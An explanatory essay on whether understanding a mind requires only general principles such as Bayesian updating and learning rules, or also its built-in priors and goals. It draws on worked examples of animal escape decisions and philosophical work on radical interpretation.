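# What it takes to understand a mind: general principles, or its built-in knowledge and goals

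## The question and the ideas it needs

Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about what someone must know to understand a mind. Some think a few general principles are enough, such as a rule for learning or rational choice. Others think that understanding a mind also requires knowing what it assumes from the start and what it wants. A third view is that the part of the brain that learns can be described briefly, but the inborn drives that steer its learning cannot.

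An animal is feeding in long grass when something rustles a few metres away. A biologist might know that this animal revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes and then takes whichever action has the lowest expected loss. The biologist still could not predict whether it will run, because that also depends on how common the animal took predators to be before it heard the rustle, and on how much it stands to lose by staying if one is there.

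### Principles, priors and goals

A *principle*, in this debate, is a short general rule that its supporters apply to many minds. One example is Bayesian updating, in which a mind revises its degrees of belief by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. Others are reward maximisation and gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train artificial neural networks by making small, repeated adjustments to millions of internal numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. The physicist Bialek (2002) explains the appeal of such principles in *Thinking about the brain*. Researchers had found several tasks at which brains perform nearly as well as physics allows, but a collection of unrelated examples would have disappointed him, and he wanted "some principled view of what the brain does well".

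A *prior* is what a mind assumes before it gets a given piece of evidence. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) gives the example of an animal looking for food where 50 per cent of patches are poor, 40 per cent are middling and 10 per cent are rich. Those figures are its prior for any patch it has just entered. If poor patches hold two items, middling ones eight and rich ones twenty, finding a third item rules out a poor patch. The animal should then put the chance of a rich one at 20 per cent, leaving aside how quickly it found the items. Statisticians call the revised distribution the posterior, and it becomes the prior for whatever the animal finds next.

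A *goal* is what a mind's choices aim at. Formally, it is a function that scores outcomes, such as a utility or reward to maximise or a loss to minimise; the difference doesn't matter here. The builders of an artificial network specify its objective themselves, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out, whereas neuroscientists have to reverse-engineer something like an objective for each region of a brain. Even when the objective is known, there is still a lot to describe. From an evolutionary standpoint, a brain's only objective is to help produce offspring, but biologists still have to work out what the brain does.

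Something is *built-in* if it is present before individual experience, whether evolution or a designer put it there. *Learned content* is the knowledge, habits and values that a mind acquires from experience. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example that adults know balloons consist of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to carry them, which presumably nobody is born knowing. Priors can be learned as well as built-in. Valone's forager, for example, may have learned how rare rich patches are by visiting patches. Goals can also come from experience.

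### One rule, three animals

The rule that the biologist relied on has an exact form. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, set out its ingredients: a prior, a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the evidence under each state of the world, and a loss function, which puts a cost on each error. Write *h* for a hypothesis about the world and *e* for the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior:

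P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

For each action *a* open to it, the mind then works out an expected loss, summing over every hypothesis:

EL(a) = Σₕ L(a, h) × P(h | e)

It takes the action for which this number is smallest. The number is the action's loss in each possible state of the world, multiplied by the probability of that state given the evidence and summed over all the states. The formula is not specific to animals. *The Bayes factor to discriminate Molière and Corneille* uses it, with two hypotheses, to decide which playwright to credit with a disputed play.

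A rustle has a probability of 0.8 if a predator is near and 0.2 if none is. Running removes the danger completely and has a loss of 1 whether or not a predator is near. Staying has a loss of 0 if there is no predator and L if there is one. The expected loss of staying is therefore L times the posterior probability of a predator, and the animal runs when that product is greater than 1.

A calm animal starts with a prior of 0.1 for a predator and faces an L of 3. When it hears the rustle, the weights in Bayes' rule are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a predator and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for no predator, so the posterior for a predator is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Staying has an expected loss of about 0.92, which is slightly better than running, so the animal stays. A wary animal faces the same L but starts with a prior of 0.5. A vulnerable animal has the calm one's prior of 0.1, but its L is 19 because it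 is too slow to get away once a predator is close.

| Animal | Prior | L | Posterior after the rustle | Expected loss of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.92 | stays |
| Wary | 0.5 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | runs |
| Vulnerable | 0.1 | 19 | 0.31 | 5.85 | runs |

All three animals follow the same principle without error. Silence is also evidence, since it is four times as likely when no predator is about. After silence, the expected loss from staying falls to 0.08 for the calm animal, 0.60 for the wary one and 0.51 for the vulnerable one, and they all keep feeding. An observer who watched them only on quiet days would see no difference between them. Even when an animal flees at the rustle, its flight alone does not show whether the prior or the stakes caused it, because different pairs of prior and goal can produce the same behaviour.

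Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same arithmetic to make sense of panic attacks. If running from a possible lion uses 100 calories and being attacked would be as bad as losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. An animal that runs when the chance is 1 in 100 will run from nothing 99 times in 100. Someone who knew the rule but had the wrong calorie figures might well call the animal irrational.

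Some real animals resemble the calm animal. *What Need for Speed?* describes "island tameness", the weak defences of species that have lived for a very long time on islands where some kinds of predator are missing. A lizard cannot feed or regulate its temperature properly while it hides, so where predators are rare, a readiness to run is mostly waste. People then bring in cats, and feral cats alone account for at least 48 documented extinctions of island species. The match with the example is loose, because island lizards may differ from their mainland relatives in their bodies as well as their expectations, and these lizards also sprint more slowly.

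In people, cleaner evidence that the stakes matter comes from experiments in the 1940s on the faintest flash of light a person can see. Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne, in New York, found a threshold of five to seven photons, while van der Velden, in the Netherlands, found two. Barlow later explained, as Bialek recounts, that the subjects' eyes were much the same but the experiments treated false alarms differently. The New York team included blank trials to make sure that nobody reported a flash when there was none, which forced subjects to set a high bar, while van der Velden tolerated some false reports. Bialek also shows mathematically that priors matter, because the best threshold changes with the probability of a signal.

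Whether animals really carry out such calculations is disputed. According to Valone's review, nine species of birds and mammals exploit food patches as Bayesian models predict, and bumblebees, fruit flies and three bird species behave differently after experience with different distributions of food or mates. Critics reply that the computation is too demanding for animals in complex environments, and Valone writes only of "Bayesian-like" estimation. The example holds either way, because an animal using a rule of thumb would still need some setting for how readily to flee, and the rule would not supply it. Biologists who model real escapes have had to include such settings. In the model that *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses* describes, an animal flees once the energy it would use to flee is no more than what it would lose by staying, weighted by the perceived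 probability of attack. The model also includes the animal's energy reserves and a coefficient for its past experience, habituation and internal state.

### What "understanding a mind" may mean

Whether a biologist who knows the rule but not the numbers understands the animal depends on what "understand" means. People use the word for at least five achievements: predicting a mind, explaining why it acts, intervening on it, building one like it, and grasping its reasons as a person's reasons.

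The purest case of prediction is Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues made by training a Llama language model further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. It predicted those choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had written for the separate tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call the result a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Their best argument is that a network like Centaur could learn equally well to reproduce data from creatures whose memories became more available as time passed, which no serious theory of human memory allows. Prediction can still help researchers who want an explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that researchers have since used Centaur as a benchmark, refining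 a readable model of a single task until it predicts almost as well. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) similarly argues that better prediction of brain activity does not by itself explain anything, but that ranking models by accuracy gives researchers explanations to test. If accuracy and explanation conflict, Tarhan, in *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It*, would give up some accuracy for principles simple enough to explain to another person in plain English.

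*Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, distinguishes two forms of explanation. A mechanistic explanation cites parts and processes, such as sound reaching the ear, neurons firing and leg muscles contracting. A functional explanation cites what the action was for. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use an example from William James to show what the functional kind adds. Iron filings drawn toward a magnet stay pressed against an obstacle in the way, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall to reach Juliet. Because his goal stays fixed while his path varies, anyone who knows the goal can make sense of a path they have never seen. A functional explanation of what the animal in the grass does needs a goal as well as a rule.

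Intervening on a mind requires knowing what would change its behaviour. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) says that a model which reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it. That is true only if the predictions still hold after the change, and the three animals show how they may fail. So far the wary and vulnerable animals have behaved alike, feeding when the grass is silent and running when it rustles. If both are moved to a place where a predator is near one time in ten, and have long enough to learn this, the wary animal's prior drops to 0.1. It then matches the calm animal in every respect and stays when the grass rustles. The vulnerable animal already had a prior of 0.1, so it keeps running. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the animals' past behaviour alone, however accurately it was recorded.

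The idea that people understand what they can build is old. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* traces it to Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century philosopher who concluded that humans could understand only the things they made. Neural networks are a difficult case for this idea. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that its makers, who understand every line, cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

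People also want understanding from one another. Grimm (2017), in *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, imagines a traveller from a distant part of the universe who has mapped how a man's beliefs, desires and actions depend on each other. The man might still complain that the traveller did not really understand him, because the traveller had never taken up his cares and worries and imagined what it would be like to have them. Grimm's historical example is the slave market at Ephesus, where the classicist Mary Beard guesses that the Romans thought they were doing their shopping. To see it their way, a modern visitor has to recover assumptions (roughly, priors) that the buyers hardly noticed because they were so familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) records two objections to this method: people easily project their own concerns onto others, and someone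 can live through a series of events without being able to explain them.

### Minds in general and one mind in particular

The question also depends on whether we want to understand minds in general or one particular mind. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld observe that a person may understand biological adaptation in general and then, by applying that knowledge to a fawn, come to understand why fawns have spots. Similarly, the expected-loss rule belongs to an account of minds in general, while the numbers 0.1 and 3 belong to an account of one animal. Bialek wanted the general account. A vet who wonders whether a particular dog will bite wants an account of that dog, and a theorem about rational choice will not help much.

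How precisely the vet needs to know an animal's prior depends on how close it is to the threshold for running. If L is 3, an animal that hears the rustle runs when its prior is above one in nine and stays when it is below. The vet can therefore predict that an animal will run by knowing only that its prior is between 0.2 and 0.9. The calm animal is harder to predict because its prior of 0.1 is just below the threshold, so a small overestimate would reverse the prediction.

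Sufficient knowledge of priors and goals is thus a much weaker requirement than complete knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on the purpose. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, with a good deal of information about each, and all of that affects what a person expects next. If understanding people required knowing all of this, nobody would ever have understood anyone else. Grimm accepts that full understanding of another person may be impossible for humans, and holds that understanding comes in degrees.

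The views differ partly over which of these things they mean. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works, which is sensible if the aim is to build a mind or to describe minds in general. Someone who insists on priors and goals more often wants to know what a single mind will do, or why. To that extent both can be right. But even if they agree to talk only about predicting one animal, they can still disagree about where its prior and its stakes come from. *What Need for Speed?* starts from the expectation that defences reflect the local risk of predation. If that held closely enough, we could work out the numbers from a general principle and a survey of the island. If it does not, someone has to find them separately for each species, and perhaps for each animal.

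## The view that a few general principles are enough

A biologist who wanted to work out an animal's prior and its stakes from general principles, instead of measuring them one at a time, would need principles that explain a great deal. Some researchers expect to find them. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) call it a "fascinating hypothesis" that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence, with no need for an "encyclopedic list of heuristics". They think that if the hypothesis is true, it will be easier to understand human intelligence and to build intelligent machines. But they concede that, as in physics, the principles alone would not predict what a system as complex as a brain does, and that simulating one might take a lot of computation.

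The principles Goyal and Bengio have in mind are mostly *inductive biases*, the preferences that lead a learner to choose one explanation over another when both fit the evidence. Suppose a learner is watching a lamp with two switches. The lamp is dark when both are off and lights when either one is on by itself. The lamp might light whenever at least one switch is on, or only when exactly one is. Both rules fit the evidence, but they give opposite predictions for when both switches are on, so the learner needs some preference that did not come from watching the lamp. More generally, under the no-free-lunch theorem, which they cite, no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose, because any algorithm generalises better on some problems than on others.

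Their few principles therefore include assumptions about the world. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small detector at every point of an image, which amounts to assuming that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. Goyal and Bengio would add other assumptions, such as that a change in the world usually has a local cause. They describe such assumptions as "training data in disguise", since a learner without them can make up for it with more examples. These assumptions are priors, but they are general enough to count as principles too, since none of them is about predators or balloons in particular.

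### The precedent of physics

In LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen argues for the hypothesis from the history of science. In the sixteenth century, he writes, only a foolish optimist would have expected one simple set of principles to explain stars, planets and comets, which move in such different ways. Newton's theory of gravitation then explained them all, along with the tides and the flight of projectiles. Mendeleev's periodic table brought similar order to the variety of chemical substances, and a few rules from quantum mechanics later explained the table. Nielsen concludes only that the apparent complexity of brains is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation. That seems right, although his examples leave out the mysteries that turned out to have no simple explanation.

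Nielsen then measures the brain's complexity in two ways, by its connections and by its genes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and even a coarse description of them would take some 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain (a guess he makes for the sake of argument), then 125 million bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's, about as much information as 25 million words of English. The full wiring takes roughly half a billion times more information, so the genes can encode only a broad plan of it. Still, 25 million words is about the length of thirty King James Bibles, and that figure leaves out everything humans share with chimpanzees, which presumably includes fear, hunger and most other drives.

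An experiment on ferrets gives the hypothesis some direct support. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team reported rerouting the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual orientations, less orderly than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. Apparently the same way of learning can serve more than one sense. Nielsen calls the support limited because the tests measured only very crude aspects of vision.

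Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposite view: "The trick is that there is no trick." Brains have hundreds of regions with different structures, and Minsky thought intelligence came from this diversity. Nielsen, writing before large language models, replies that different regions might still grow out of common principles, just as comets and planets follow one law of gravity. Yet he doubts that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. He still wants researchers to act as though one exists, because he thinks optimists discover more.

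### When thinking has a price

The writer Pamela McCorduck also makes the comparison with Newton in *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, where she calls current knowledge of intelligence "pre-Newtonian". She puts her hopes in a programme that Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum set out in *Computational rationality* (2015). They start with the rule that the animal in the grass followed, but write of maximising expected utility instead of minimising expected loss. They add that calculation itself uses resources.

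Their example is a driver on the way to give an important talk who sees a traffic jam ahead just before reaching the last exit for miles. The ideal choice is the route with the best chance of arriving on time, but working through every possible future would take longer than the driver has. So the driver must also decide how long to think, and the same rule applies to that decision. If V(t) is the expected value of the choice after t seconds of thought, and C(t) is the value lost by delaying that long, the driver should stop at the t for which V(t) − C(t) is largest.

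Gershman and colleagues use this idea to explain errors that psychologists had cited as evidence against human rationality. One way to approximate Bayes' rule with little computation is to draw a few hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and act on whichever comes up most often. If the evidence gives one of two options a 0.7 chance of being right, an exact reasoner always picks it and is right 70 per cent of the time. A reasoner who draws a single sample is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and one who draws three samples and follows the majority is right 61 per cent of the time. In this example, each sample takes one second and carrying out a choice takes ten.

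| Samples per choice | Chance of being right | Seconds per choice | Right choices per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 0.50 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13 | 2.8 |

Taking one sample is best, even though anyone who examined a single choice would think the reasoner careless. If carrying out a choice took a hundred seconds, taking three samples would be better than taking one.

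Some evidence suggests that people and animals economise in this way. Readers stumble over "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", and so does a simulated reader that can hold only twenty hypotheses at a time, because it often drops the correct reading before it reaches the last word. People sorting lists choose strategies that trade time against accuracy sensibly. After moderate training, rats and other animals lose interest in a food once experimenters have paired it with illness, but after very long training they keep working for it. Gershman and colleagues argue that after long training a stored habit is nearly as accurate as planning and takes much less computation, so the animal stops planning. *Resource-rational analysis*, a later statement of the approach, makes the rational use of limited resources its "unifying principle".

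However, the principle that a mind should maximise expected utility doesn't specify the utilities. In the table, the answer depended on the ten seconds and on what a right choice was worth, and somebody had to supply both. Gershman and colleagues expect a mind's shortcuts to suit the organism's "specific needs", so a psychologist who wants to apply the theory has to find out what those needs are. They admit that a genuine unifying theory "remains mostly a promise".

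### Short recipes and long results

Lillicrap and Kording prefer general principles for a different reason. They argue that the alternative may be impossible. Engineers can inspect every connection in a network that has learned to recognise objects, and can run any experiment on it, but they still do not understand it, so complete information is not enough. According to Lillicrap and Kording, the engineers lack a short description of the network, and so far nobody has understood a system of this kind without one.

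They illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules, in order of importance, will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way even to evaluate a position. Counting only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 possibilities at each, Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. A piece of advice that ruled out half of them would barely help, since 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹ would remain. People have filled books with useful rules for Go, but after any short list of rules, the remaining ones still matter a great deal.

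Engineers have tried to shrink trained networks, but Lillicrap and Kording report that networks for sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for a human to make sense of. They attribute this to the complexity of the world, since most of the information in such a network comes from what it has seen. People can both recognise objects and play Go, and they seem to know more than a megabyte about their own language alone, so a person should be harder to summarise than a network that does only one of those tasks.

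Lillicrap and Kording expect the same division in brains, since brains also change with experience. What a brain has learned may have no short description, but the biology that sets it up for learning is limited by human DNA, which holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Much of that is redundant, and most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably aren't specific to the brain. Even so, the limit is weak, because by Nielsen's conversion it equals 1.2 billion words of English, enough to specify many particular fears and appetites alongside a learning rule. The inborn part of a mind is therefore finite and contains far less information than the wiring, but it need not be simple.

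Many neuroscientists hope for something between the two, a compact account of what a working brain is doing. They are encouraged by the example of gases, since temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict and control a gas even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no lasting record of their past, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They allow that a rough summary might work for something simple, such as eye movements.

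Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are more hopeful. They argue that a few biological facts, combined with the task a brain has to solve, predict what single neurons respond to. Two of the facts are that a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons carry two independent quantities, each ranging from −1 to 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, a baseline rate of 1 keeps its firing rate from going negative. If each carries an equal mix of both, the baseline has to be about 1.41 to convey the same information, so the mixed arrangement requires 41 per cent more firing on average. Saving energy therefore favours neurons that each respond to one thing. Such neurons are common, and include some of the cells that help an animal track its position. If this holds widely, researchers could work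 out from individual neurons how a brain solves a problem, which Lillicrap and Kording thought might be prohibitively hard. But researchers need to know the task to use this method, and Whittington and Dorrell say that in vision they often do not. They call their own thesis "a long way from substantiated".

### The goal inside the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists to study a mind's *recipe*, meaning what is in place before learning starts. For an artificial network, this is an architecture, a learning rule such as gradient descent, and a loss function, with the data named separately. A loss function is formally a goal, and a convolutional architecture carries a prior, so the recipe already includes some of the built-in knowledge and goals that the rival camp thinks we need to know. The two views are therefore closer than they first appear, though the goal in the recipe is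 the goal of training, and the trained network may not end up with the same one.

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) recommend the same three components to everyone who studies brain circuits. The paper has 32 authors, including Kording and Bengio, and is more optimistic than Lillicrap and Kording's. Richards and colleagues expect faster progress in both theory and experiment, whereas Lillicrap and Kording mainly warn that much current work may be unable to deliver what neuroscientists want.

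The length of the recipe depends on how many objectives it contains. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already hypothesised, in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), that a brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as the animal develops. If they are right, a brain's "objective" may be a long list, and we would need to ask separately how complex an animal's innate drives are.

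The recipe is also hard to find. Andrew Saxe was among the 32, but a year later Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, complained that the framework gave experimenters "only the scantiest roadmap". Researchers usually test a proposed recipe by checking whether a network trained with it matches recordings from a brain, but a good match is weak evidence for any particular recipe. The best image-recognition networks account for 60 per cent of the variation in the responses of neurons in one visual area of the monkey brain, but networks that are substantially worse at recognising images account for just 5 per cent less. In human brain scans, trained networks match most visual regions only 5 to 10 per cent better than untrained ones. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures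 and objectives predicted visual activity almost equally well. That paper also lists training data as a fourth thing to vary, and treats the free-energy principle, which proposes a single objective for all brains, as one candidate among many.

Saxe and colleagues take a better approach, simplifying networks until mathematicians can work out exactly how they learn. In one such network, the broad distinctions in the data account for more of the correlations between inputs and outputs than the fine ones do, and the network learns them first. It separates animals from plants before roses from daisies, in fairly sudden stages, and makes temporary mistakes along the way. Children learn in the same order and also make mistakes, such as thinking that worms have bones. Networks with no intermediate layers do not go through these stages, so according to the theory, those layers produce them. This is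 probably the best evidence that a principle can explain something specific about minds. Researchers who look for such laws of training now call their field learning mechanics. But the principle explains a pattern that most children share, and would not be enough to work out what a particular child believes about worms.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew the same distinction between simple methods and complicated contents from the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. General methods also beat built-in human knowledge in Go, two decades later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that designers should build in only the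 methods that can discover such contents, chiefly search and learning.

Sutton's evidence concerns what works for engineers as computing gets cheaper. An animal has one short life and may not survive its first mistake about a predator, so natural selection could have favored animals born with what he would leave out. His own examples also include built-in content. Each game came with a definition of winning, and the vision networks he praises use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", although space and symmetry are both on his list of things designers should not build in.

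### Momentum or fitness

AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument about rationality. *Something like realism about rationality* traces the debate to 2018, when Richard Ngo described a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for anything that moves, but an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings, and no biologist can write an equation for it based on a few simpler traits. Ngo called the mindset "realism about rationality" and was sceptical of it. The debate was partly about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, was right to work on mathematical theories of ideal agents.

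Several people replied that Ngo had underrated the mathematics of fitness. Biologists have the Price equation, for instance. If offspring inherit a trait z exactly, and w is the number of offspring an individual has, the average of the trait changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

In words, the trait spreads to the extent that individuals with more of it have more offspring. The equation holds for both beetles and bacteria, but someone has to study the beetles to find out which ones will have more offspring. The expected-loss rule is likewise exact and general, but using it requires specifying the prior and the losses.

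Abram Demski, who worked at the institute, accepted that rationality was closer to fitness but denied that this was a reason not to study it. He argued that biologists who had never heard of evolution should want to invent it, if only to explain why animals have so much in common. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the real issue was precision. An imprecise theory can support conclusions about things close to it, but people cannot build one such theory on another the way engineers build computers on logic gates. Shah expected theories of rationality to stay imprecise, and thought real AI systems were at least two levels above them.

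The exchange in the thread closest to the dispute about minds began when one participant observed that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are much more complicated than the one students learn, and human intelligence might likewise be a long list of special tricks. Somebody answered that a simple method might still discover all the tricks. The reply was that gradient descent is such a method, and knowing it is not enough to understand how the resulting networks behave.

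Ngo now endorses something close to the realism he once doubted. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics also bears on artificial minds.

### One mind, or how minds arise

Suppose an engineer trains two networks with the same 100 lines of code, one on photographs of pets and the other on chest X-rays. The code explains equally well how each network learned its task, but nobody could tell from it which one would detect pneumonia. With the data as well, the engineer could train another network that detects pneumonia, but would understand it no better than the first.

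Defenders of general principles can answer that physics is no different. Newton's laws do not predict a comet's path until an astronomer supplies its position and velocity, and nobody concludes that Newton failed to explain comets. Goyal and Bengio make this point in their concession. The comparison works well for minds in general but badly for a particular mind, which takes far more information to describe. A comet's position and velocity are six numbers. If a person knows a megabyte about each of those 30,000 categories of objects, which Lillicrap and Kording think possible, someone would have to supply 30 gigabytes before the laws of learning could predict what that person will think next.

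They have a better answer, which is that knowing the recipe lets people make new networks. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function can change them and get a different network, while someone given only the trained network can use it for little except the task it already performs. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes a similar standard, that engineers should perhaps say they understand a system when they can fix it or train a better one. By that standard, knowing the recipe is most of what it takes to understand a network.

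Understanding one mind doesn't require a summary of everything in it. So another objection that defenders can raise, that the rival view asks for the impossible because nobody can summarise 30 gigabytes, isn't decisive. The vet with the dog needed to know only whether the dog's expectation of danger was above or below a threshold. Similarly, someone who knows that a Go program is trying to win, and that it is much stronger than its opponent, can predict who will win without being able to predict a single move. That prediction depends on knowing the program's goal, which can be stated in one word but doesn't follow from any theory of learning.

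## The view that a mind is understood through what it assumes and wants

Someone who predicts that a Go program will win because it is trying to win is interpreting the program. They explain its moves by its goal and by what it assumes about the board. Philosophers have studied interpretation mostly in people, and have worked out in some detail how anyone could discover what another mind assumes and wants. General principles have a role in their work, but a different one from the role Goyal and Bengio or Sutton had in mind.

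### Solving for Karl

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) concerns an interpreter who does not know a speaker's language. In Davidson's example, Kurt says "Es regnet". If the interpreter knew that Kurt believed it was raining and wanted to say so, the meaning would be easy to guess. But it is hard to find out what Kurt believes without understanding what he says, so the interpreter has to rely on what any outsider could observe. If Kurt agrees with "Es regnet" whenever rain is falling near him, the words could mean that it is raining, or they could mean that it is dry, in which case Kurt is wrong each time. Davidson's interpreter rules out the second reading by assuming that Kurt is right about most things. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that a theory of what someone means must also specify some of what they believe.

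David Lewis (1974) posed a larger version of the problem in *Radical Interpretation*, which has the same title as Davidson's paper. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the charge of every particle in his body and all the light and sound he has ever absorbed. The interpreter knows nothing yet about Karl's beliefs, desires or meanings, and has to "solve for the rest". Lewis wanted to explain how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones, not to offer a practical method, and he proposed six principles that connect the two kinds of fact.

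| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would if we had lived his life |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences |
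| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Four of these principles deal with language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Truthfulness requires Karl to want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and to believe there is one when he hears others shout it. Generativity rules out an endless dictionary that assigns a meaning to each sentence separately. Manifestation lets the interpreter infer Karl's beliefs from what he says, unless he has a reason to lie. The Triangle Principle then lets the interpreter restate each belief in our language.

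Charity and Rationalization deal with Karl himself. In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter first uses only these two principles to work out everything Karl believes and desires, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then works out what his words mean. The first step could apply equally well to an animal that cannot speak. Rationalization applies the expected-loss rule in reverse, so the interpreter must give Karl beliefs and desires that make whatever he does his best option. Charity allows Karl to disagree with us, but requires that a single way of learning from evidence would have led us to our beliefs and Karl to his, and that the same basic values underlie our desires and his. Lewis adds that these requirements need only hold approximately, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

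The animal in the grass shows how the two principles work together. If it feeds in silence and runs from the rustle, an interpreter using Rationalization alone cannot tell whether it is the wary animal or the vulnerable one. But if a predator was near on one occasion in ten in the animal's history, the interpreter can use Charity to assign the animal a prior of 0.1. The probability of a predator is then 0.08 / 0.26 after a rustle and 0.02 / 0.74 after silence. Since the animal runs from the rustle, L must be more than 3.25, and since it keeps feeding in silence, L must be less than 37. That range is still wide, and computer scientists have since proved that behaviour alone may not determine an agent's goals. Lewis's interpreter can use more than behaviour, though, and could narrow the range by checking how fast the animal can run.

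### A form to fill in

Lewis describes the general theory of persons as "a schema for particular theories of particular persons". The interpreter produces a theory of Karl by filling in the schema with his beliefs, desires and meanings. The interpreter therefore uses the general principles to understand Karl's beliefs and desires.

Lewis also insists that the principles amount to "a mass of platitudes of common sense". Everyone already has the concepts of belief and desire, so the theory that defines them cannot contain scientific discoveries that most people have never heard of. If Lewis is right, someone who knows only the principles knows no more about Karl than they did before they heard of him, which makes the case for priors and goals much stronger.

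Lewis's general principles already include assumptions about what a mind believes and wants, although their supporters can rightly reply that we need such principles to describe a mind's knowledge and goals at all. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that Karl shares our basic values, which are a goal, and our way of learning, which is a prior. An interpreter who applied the principle to an octopus could easily attribute the wrong desires to it. The philosopher David Chalmers has since extended Lewis's problem to AI systems, where the same worry arises.

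In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) made the theory rely more on such background facts. He now held that we should interpret Karl by whatever scheme works best for his kind as a whole, which requires knowing what is normal for that kind. He compares Karl to a defective mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17, but in the defective one that state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, provided he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people.

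One objection is that two different interpretations might satisfy all the principles perfectly. Lewis replied that a proof of this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a "credo", and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

Daniel Dennett's version requires much less of the interpreter, who doesn't need to know where all the particles are first. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, but it is easier to assume that it will work as its makers designed it to. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's account of this "design stance" and of the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This method uses something like Charity and Rationalization.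 Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way really has beliefs.

### What a skill started from

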